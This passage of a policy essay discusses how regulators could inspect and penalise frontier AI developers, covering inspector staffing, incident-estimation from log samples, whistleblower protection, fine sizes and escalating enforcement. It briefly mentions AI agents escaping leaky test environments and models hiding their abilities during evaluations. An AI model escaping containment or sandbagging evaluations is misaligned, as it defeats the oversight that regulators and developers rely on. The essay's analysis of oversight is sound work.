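The AI Office's unit for the riskiest models reportedly has 36 people. That would be three for each of a dozen developers, if they did nothing but inspect. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, or about 13 per developer (cited in Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The models may change a great deal before then, so 2030 seems late.

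Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep experienced researchers, and they give this as one of their main reasons for preferring private auditors. Pay is part of the difficulty, because developers can offer shares as well as salaries, which a civil service can't match.

Secondment, in which an expert joins the regulator for a year or two while keeping a job elsewhere, is cheaper than competing on pay. Secondees could come from universities or evaluation organisations. A secondee from a developer would know where to look, but would have a conflict of interest when inspecting a rival or a future colleague. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions in an audit without leading it, a compromise that would suit regulators too. For example, someone who used to build test environments could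 explain how they leak, and a permanent official could decide whether the developer had broken its promise.

Paying inspectors more might also be worth the cost even if hiring more of them isn't. In the other Gujarat experiment, doubling the number of visits barely improved compliance, because the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Similarly, ten inspectors who know which logs to request from an AI lab may achieve more than 50 without that knowledge.

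### Reports and warnings from inside

Inspectors can also use incident reports to decide where to look, but a developer that monitors badly will have fewer incidents to report. Random log checks offer a way to estimate how many are missing:

total incidents ≈ incidents reported ÷ share of sampled incidents that the developer had reported

Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents in a year. Inspectors search a random sample of its logs and find 20 incidents, of which the developer had reported 8, or 40%. The true total is then about 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. This is probably still too low, because some incidents leave no trace in the logs and inspectors will miss others. But the regulator would know that the developer had left more than half of its incidents unreported, and a second company that reported 140 out of 150 would get credit for its honesty instead of looking more than twice as dangerous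 as the first.

The alternative is for an employee to speak up. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026, and the two sides disagree about why. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

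The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

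Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they meant well, and OpenAI may be unable to give details without revealing those secrets. Or it may have used a confidentiality rule against people it found inconvenient. Even if OpenAI acted properly, the departures can weaken inspections through general deterrence. Other employees have now seen three colleagues leave after a dispute that, on Korbak's account, involved talking to an outside evaluator, and some will be more careful about what they tell the next one.

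California's SB 53 bars a developer from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the act only protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, not to private evaluators such as METR. If private evaluators are to do the work of inspectors, the law should protect employees who talk to them, at least when the evaluator has agreed to keep the information confidential.

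The law should also specify what employees may disclose. A researcher who has to guess whether an answer breaks company policy will often say nothing, and one who guesses wrong in good faith could lose their career.

### Objections

Inspectors will usually know less about a model than the people who built it, but for many checks this doesn't matter. An OSHA inspector can see that a press has no guard without being a better metalworker than the shop's owner. Similarly, an inspector doesn't need to be a great researcher to find out whether a test machine can reach the internet. Apollo Research notes that an outside evaluator can specialise in detecting deception and spread that work over several developers, so on some questions the outsider may know more than the developer.

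The objection is much stronger when inspectors must judge whether a test is adequate. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran the test it promised, but only an expert can judge whether the test would reveal a model that was hiding its abilities, and sometimes even experts can't. Inspection won't settle the question in those cases, but it may reveal that the developer doesn't know the answer either, which would be useful to learn before a release.

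A second objection is that any rules will soon be out of date. Relying on the developer's own framework helps, because a company can revise its framework much faster than a legislature can pass a law. But the company can also revise it when a promise becomes inconvenient. Inspectors should therefore examine each change and the reasons for it, and be suspicious when a developer moves a threshold just before a model would cross it. Findings should also be conditional. If an inspector approved a model for use without internet access and the developer later connects it, the approval should lapse.

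Christoph warns that the EU could collect documents that satisfy the law but contain little information about safety. This happened in Gujarat, which had strict audit rules for years but whose regulator barely read the reports. Bardach and Kagan would also expect a developer given a checklist to do what is on it and volunteer nothing else. Lawyers may draft every safety document with the inspector in mind, and engineers may stop writing down their doubts.

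The best protection is to make inspectors test things themselves. A regulator can also test its inspectors by having someone plant a harmless fault, such as an unanswered alarm, and seeing whether the next inspection finds it. If inspectors miss most of the planted faults, they are probably missing real ones too.

A regulator would learn more from a trial, but randomly choosing which developers to inspect won't work well with so few of them. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose three to inspect. The strongest possible result would be that all three inspected developers improved more than the other three, and that would still have a 1 in 20 chance of happening by luck alone.

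The regulator could randomise within developers instead. If six companies have 20 relevant teams each, it could inspect 60 of the 120 teams, chosen by lottery. Six months later, it could use a random sample of logs to compare how often the two groups left a test unmonitored. Teams talk to each other, so the uninspected ones might improve too. The comparison would then understate the benefit of inspections, but it would still be better evidence than anyone has now.

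## Setting penalties and publicity for AI developers

A developer that skips a week of promised safety tests could plausibly gain tens of millions of dollars, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every violation. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of turnover could deter it, in some cases even if the chance of being caught were only 4%. No fine can match a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns, which is a good reason to penalise unsafe practices before they cause harm. Evidence from American air pollution rules favours small penalties at first and much larger ones for companies that don't fix the problem. Publicity might also deter developers, because they depend on researchers who can easily find other jobs, but there is little evidence for this.

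### What a week's head start is worth

Under Becker's rule, a fine deters a violation only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. The lowest chance of punishment that would deter a developer is therefore

p = gain from the violation ÷ size of the penalty

Anthropic is a convenient example because it published its accounts before its stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives its revenue for the quarter to September as $16.956 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic also reports a "run rate" of $81 billion a year, or almost $1.6 billion a week, but most of that figure is extrapolated from 28 days of sales.

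Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic's safety framework promised a week of tests before each release, and that it skipped them for one model. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The new model raises revenue by 10% from the day of its release.
- Half of the extra revenue goes on computing and other costs.
- Releasing a week early brings in one extra week of this income and no lasting advantage.
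- Anthropic is indifferent to risk and considers only the money.
- The authorities treat the skipped tests as one violation and impose the maximum penalty.

The gain is then

$1.3 billion × 10% × 50% = $65 million

The 50% is a rough figure. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, but some of that probably paid for training new models. The 10% is a guess, so the table also shows the results if the model adds 1% or 30%.

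| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed if the model adds 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| $250,000 a day for 30 days | $7.5 million | 87% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| $250,000 a day for a year | $91 million | 7% | 71% | Over 100% |
| EU, 3% of 2025 revenue | $138 million | 5% | 47% | Over 100% |
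| EU, 3% of 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | 0.4% | 4% | 13% |

"Over 100%" means the penalty is smaller than the gain, so the penalty alone can't deter the violation. In the middle case, the gain is 65 times California's maximum. For our metalworking shop, the guard cost 80 times the expected penalty, at a 1% chance of inspection. A developer would have almost as little financial reason to comply even if California were certain to punish it. The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft of SB 53 would also have been too small.

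The maximum European fine depends heavily on when it is imposed, because the Commission bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion even if the fourth quarter only matches the third. If the relevant year is the one before the fine, a decision in January 2027 instead of December 2026 would raise the maximum about elevenfold.

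Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, though. OSHA's average fine for a serious violation is about 28% of the maximum. If the Commission were equally lenient, it would need to punish about 15% of violations in the middle case instead of 4%. That still seems achievable for an agency that can ask every developer for its test records.

The daily fine comes from the Schatz–Warner bill, which isn't law. It grows only while the violation continues, so a regulator that discovered the missing tests after a week could collect just $1.75 million. Daily fines are therefore better at getting a company to fix a problem than at cancelling a profit it has already made.

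The biggest uncertainty is whether a head start lasts. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 3% a week. If releasing one model a week early also brought every later model forward by a week, and new models caused all of this growth, the gain would be about 3% of revenue for as long as the growth continued. After costs, that is roughly $1 billion a year at third-quarter revenue. Even a $1.5 billion fine would then offset the gain on average only if the Commission punished about two-thirds of violations. This estimate is close to the worst case, because customers also arrive for other reasons and rivals release their own models.

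Making a company give up its profits, as Bonta wants a court to do with OpenAI, avoids some of this guesswork. But if the state catches only half of all violations, the company keeps half of its gains on average. To deter a violation, the state has to take back the gain and add a fine.

A suspension is easier to set than a fine because the regulator doesn't need to know how much the model is worth. If a developer releases a model one week early and the regulator takes it off the market for four weeks, the developer loses about four times what it gained. A 25% chance of punishment is then enough to cancel the expected gain. For an n-week suspension for the same violation, the required chance is 1/n. The main harm is to customers who rely on the model.

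Developers may still run tests when skipping them would save money. Many workplaces fit machine guards even though the expected fine is tiny, and people at AI companies have their own reasons to care about safety.

### Harm larger than the company

A government could instead wait for an accident and make the developer pay for all the damage. This gives the developer the right incentive only if it can afford to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full amount a court holds it liable for, and notes that this can happen to firms as well as individuals.

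Let q be the amount by which a precaution reduces the chance of a disaster, H the harm, A everything the company's owners could lose, and c the cost of the precaution. Society should want the precaution if c < q × H, but when H is larger than A, owners who care only about money will pay for it only if

c < q × A

Suppose a $5 billion precaution reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the owners can lose at most $2 trillion, it reduces their expected losses by only $2 billion, and they won't buy it. A larger fine doesn't help, because they still can't lose more than $2 trillion.

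For Anthropic, $2 trillion is a generous figure. The company was briefly worth slightly more than that on its first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but it has far less cash. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing raised another $81.3 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). After a disaster, victims might have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for its remaining money.

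Anthropic could easily pay for a $1 billion disaster, which is large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. It could not pay for something like an engineered pandemic, and a smaller developer would be unable to pay for less severe disasters. A company close to bankruptcy has almost nothing to lose. If a catastrophe killed most people, there might be no court left to award damages.

Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause will also do too much of the risky activity, as Shavell (2005) explains. He considers requiring minimum assets or making liability insurance compulsory as remedies. Insurance could help with medium-sized disasters, since an insurer has its own reasons to check a developer's safeguards. But Anthropic warned investors that a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover, as Franzen reports.

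The better solution is to penalise unsafe practices early, when developers can still afford the fines. Suppose each unmonitored test of a dangerous model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million per test. If inspectors catch one unmonitored test in five, a fine of $500 million makes the developer's expected penalty equal to that harm, and a large developer can pay it. But nobody knows whether the true chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, so the fine would have to rest on a rough judgement. Waiting for a catastrophe to reveal the right number would be much worse.

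### Starting low and escalating

Large fines are slow to impose, and companies fight them. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to use fines sparingly. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases should end. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and eventually criminal charges or the loss of a licence. It moves back down when the company improves.

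Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better if everyone knows that the regulator has severe sanctions and will use them. A regulator with only one drastic sanction is weaker, because it can't credibly threaten to close a company over a minor breach. They also wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, so that friendly talks wouldn't turn into regulatory capture. The AI Office's private dialogues with developers don't meet that condition.

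The best evidence that escalation works comes from the EPA, which treats plants differently depending on their record. The working paper *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) covers 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. A plant that breaks air pollution rules becomes a "regular violator". If its violations are serious or repeated, the EPA can make it a "high priority violator", and it can leave that status only after resolving every outstanding violation.

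| Status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter | Chance of a large investment in pollution control per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

In one case, a Texas refinery became a high priority violator after a leak in 2011. The next year it had another minor release like those before the leak, and was fined twice as much as it would otherwise have been. It returned to normal treatment in 2013, after it had invested twice in pollution control.

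The averages alone don't show that escalation works, because high-priority violators may commit worse violations. The researchers therefore built a model of how plants weigh the cost of cleaning up against further fines and scrutiny, and used it to simulate other policies. In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that treating all violators alike would increase pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping pollution at its current level under equal treatment would require 519% higher fines.

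Escalating fines work so well in the model because the EPA doesn't know how much each plant would have to spend to clean up. Plants that can clean up cheaply do so while the fines are still small, and the large fines fall on those that keep violating. Even steeper escalation would reduce pollution only modestly.

These are simulations that assume plants have an accurate idea of how the EPA will treat them. They are still fairly good evidence because the model uses data on nearly every plant in the most polluting industries.

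Escalating penalties are harder to apply to AI because they deliberately go easy on first offences. In the working paper, fines equal to the full damage would cut the share of plants that are regular violators from 3.4% to 1.6%, though average fines would be 182 times as high. A few extra first offences are tolerable when each releases a little more smoke, but may not be when one could let a dangerous model escape, so an AI regulator should be able to skip the lenient early steps. The EPA can do this too, since some violations make a plant a high priority violator immediately.

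### From dialogue to suspension

For the leaking test environment in the earlier example, the sequence might look like this, with purely illustrative deadlines:

| Step | When the regulator takes it | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An inspector finds the leak | Stop the affected tests and close the leak within a week |
| Order | The leak is still open after a week, or another appears within a year | Carry out a specific repair by a fixed date |
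| Fine | The developer misses that date | Pay a share of its daily revenue until it complies |
| Suspension | The violation lasts another month, or an agent has already escaped | Stop using the model, internally and for customers, until an inspector confirms the repair |

An appeal shouldn't delay the next step, as Massey Energy's did at Upper Big Branch. The developer also needs a clear way back to ordinary treatment, as the Texas refinery had, because a company has less reason to improve if it expects to remain under suspicion whatever it does.

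The European Commission already has powers that roughly match all four steps, at least for models on the market. California has a wide gap between the $1 million penalty in SB 53 and a lawsuit that could take years.

The last step, suspension, is the weak point because a government may hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks use every day, and developers will know this. The threat is more credible if the regulator can order something narrower, such as cutting off the model's internet access or moving customers back to the previous version. Software companies can often restore an earlier version over a weekend, which a refinery can't do with its equipment.

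When Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It argued that the order it had received didn't meet this standard. Published steps would make such orders easier to predict and challenge.

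### Heavy fines and honest reports

A developer that expects a heavy fine for every incident it reports will report fewer incidents. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can charge less for reported violations without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for an incident is $100 million and the regulator finds 20% of unreported incidents. Not reporting an incident then costs the developer $20 million on average. If the regulator charges $19 million for a reported incident, the developer does slightly better by reporting it, and incidents still cost it almost as much as before. The regulator no longer has to look for the reported incidents, and the developer faces a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

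The discount for reporting an incident has to grow as the regulator finds fewer of the unreported ones. If it finds only 1% of them, it can fine a developer at most $1 million for an incident the developer reports. Leniency therefore works only if the regulator also carries out inspections.

SB 53 doesn't clearly offer a discount for self-reporting. Its penalty section, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets the same $1 million maximum for breaking a safety framework and for failing to report an incident, and bases the amount on severity. Suppose an incident would reveal that a developer broke its framework. If the developer reports it and the attorney general sues, it could owe up to $1 million. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it could owe up to $2 million. At those maximums, staying silent has the lower expected penalty if the chance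 of discovery is below 50%. The sums are small for these companies, but they still give developers a reason not to report.

A discount works only for incidents that the developer has noticed. Suppose the two developers from earlier, which each have 20 incidents a year and notice 16 and 4 of them respectively, report everything they notice. The regulator finds a fifth of the remaining incidents and fines the developer $100 million for each one it finds.

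| Penalty for a reported incident | Expected total, developer that notices 16 | Expected total, developer that notices 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $19 million | $384 million | $396 million |
| $5 million | $160 million | $340 million |

With the smaller discount, better monitoring saves only $12 million in penalties, which may be less than the monitoring costs, while the larger discount raises the saving to $180 million. But the careful developer then pays an average of only $8 million per incident, so it has less reason to prevent incidents. A regulator could make up for this by imposing a separate penalty for the unsafe practice behind an incident, such as a leak the developer had known about for weeks.

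The penalty discount for self-reporting should probably be larger for AI developers than in Kaplow and Shavell's theory, since regulators still know little about how these systems fail and each report may help other companies avoid the same failure. The discount shouldn't apply to a company that reports only after the victim has noticed, or one that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it. The penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than the penalty for the incident itself. OSHA's fines for poor injury record-keeping in the 1980s suggest that punishing concealment can make companies report more.

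Confidentiality also encourages reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and from 2027 will publish only anonymous totals, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. There are so few developers that readers may still guess which company had an incident. A sensible compromise would be to publicise the violations that inspectors find and the incidents that companies hide, but to withhold a company's name when it came forward promptly.

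### Whether publicity would work

OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighbouring firms mostly where workers had bargaining power. AI researchers rarely have unions, but they are scarce and rival companies compete to hire them, so each has a good deal of bargaining power alone. A developer might care more about losing ten of its best researchers after a damaging report than about a $1 million penalty.

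The comparison with factory workers is inexact because an unguarded press endangers the person who uses it. Johnson cites a 1984 study by Viscusi and O'Connor in which workers who learned about hazards in their jobs wanted more pay and were more likely to quit. A leaking test environment mainly endangers other people, so a researcher who leaves over it does so out of conscience or concern for their reputation. Some will leave, but others may stay for the pay, for the work, or because they think they can do more good inside the lab.

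Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a small news site. If other researchers choose employers for the same reason, a company with a bad safety record will find it harder to hire them.

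This evidence is only suggestive. The theory is that publicity causes resignations, or at least makes companies fear them, but Coxon's resignation caused the publicity. One departure also can't show that Anthropic became safer. Coxon said Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, which suggests that an employer's good intentions may not be enough. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is even weaker evidence, because they didn't choose to leave and the two sides disagree about the reason.

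Resignations could also make a company less safe. If the researchers who worry most about an unsafe test are the first to leave, fewer people will object to the next one, so threatening to quit may do more good than quitting.

Customers might put more pressure on AI developers than employees do. Johnson notes that BP's sales and profit margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. Franzen reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and that many of its customers have made no long-term commitment, so they could leave quickly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government action could damage its reputation with customers, employees and investors whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every risk they can think of in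 a prospectus, though, so the warning shows only that Anthropic's lawyers thought such damage was possible.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, the government could also make listed developers include safety findings in their financial reports, as mine owners must. Shareholders would have less influence at Anthropic because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single share. Shareholders could still sell, which would hurt employees who own shares.

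Officials should follow a fixed rule for publicity about AI developers, such as publishing a notice for every binding order, so that they can't spare a favoured company or single out an unpopular one. Each notice should state what the inspector found, whether the company disputes it and whether it has fixed the problem. Notices should describe failed safeguards precisely, because researchers can judge such descriptions better than most readers and are unlikely to quit over a vague accusation.

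### Deterrence among a dozen companies

An OSHA press release can influence hundreds of workplaces, but if an AI regulator oversees 12 developers, publicizing a fine against one can influence only the other 11. If the regulator already inspects every developer each year, they know to expect inspections without a press release.

Developers can learn how the regulator interprets the law from its cases against other companies. When a law requires "appropriate" safeguards, nobody knows what this means until the regulator applies it to a real case. If the Commission decided that letting an agent reach the internet during a hacking test was a violation, the lawyers at every other developer would probably know within a day. They would also notice if the Commission let the matter drop. A weak settlement in a first case could therefore lower the standard for the whole industry.

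The developers also watch one another. If all 12 do the same unsafe thing, each can argue that it followed normal practice, much as OpenAI's spokesperson did after the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator can avoid this problem by giving them all the same order and deadline and fining those that miss it. General deterrence will matter more if cheaper computing lets hundreds of companies train dangerous models, because inspectors could no longer visit them all.

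### The case against strong penalties

Strict rules might put companies that ignore safety ahead. According to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. This concern is serious if complying takes months, but much less so if it takes a week of tests and developers that run them pay no penalty. Applying the same penalties to competing companies can even ease the pressure to race, since a company can more easily wait a week if its main rivals have to wait too. That doesn't help with rivals outside the regulator's jurisdiction, which is a good argument for international agreements and for keeping the required tests short.

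A developer could also move, but moving its head office wouldn't free it from the AI Act unless it gave up its European customers. Moving only the riskiest internal tests would be easier to do and harder to notice. Regulators could respond by making a model's access to their market depend on records of how the developer tested it, wherever the tests took place.

Heavy fines for breaking their own safety frameworks may lead developers to promise less. If skipping a week of promised tests could cost a developer $1.5 billion, its cheapest response is to delete the promise from its framework. SB 53 offers some protection by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Publication alone won't stop a company that doesn't mind criticism, so any law with large fines needs minimum standards that a developer can't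 remove.

Strong penalties are hardest to defend when the duty is vague, as when the law requires only what is "appropriate". If a regulator wrongly fines even 1% of innocent companies $1.5 billion, each innocent company faces an expected cost of $15 million. Companies might respond by cancelling harmless research or spending the money on lawyers. Regulators should instead issue orders that make the duty specific, and save the largest fines for companies that disobey an order, lie to inspectors or hide an incident. An honest company can avoid all three without guessing what "appropriate" means.

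Legislators may not agree to large penalties anyway. They lowered SB 53's maximum penalty and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. If legislators will accept either audits or a higher maximum penalty but not both, the audits would probably have been more useful than the extra $9 million, since neither maximum comes close to what a developer might gain from releasing a model a week early.
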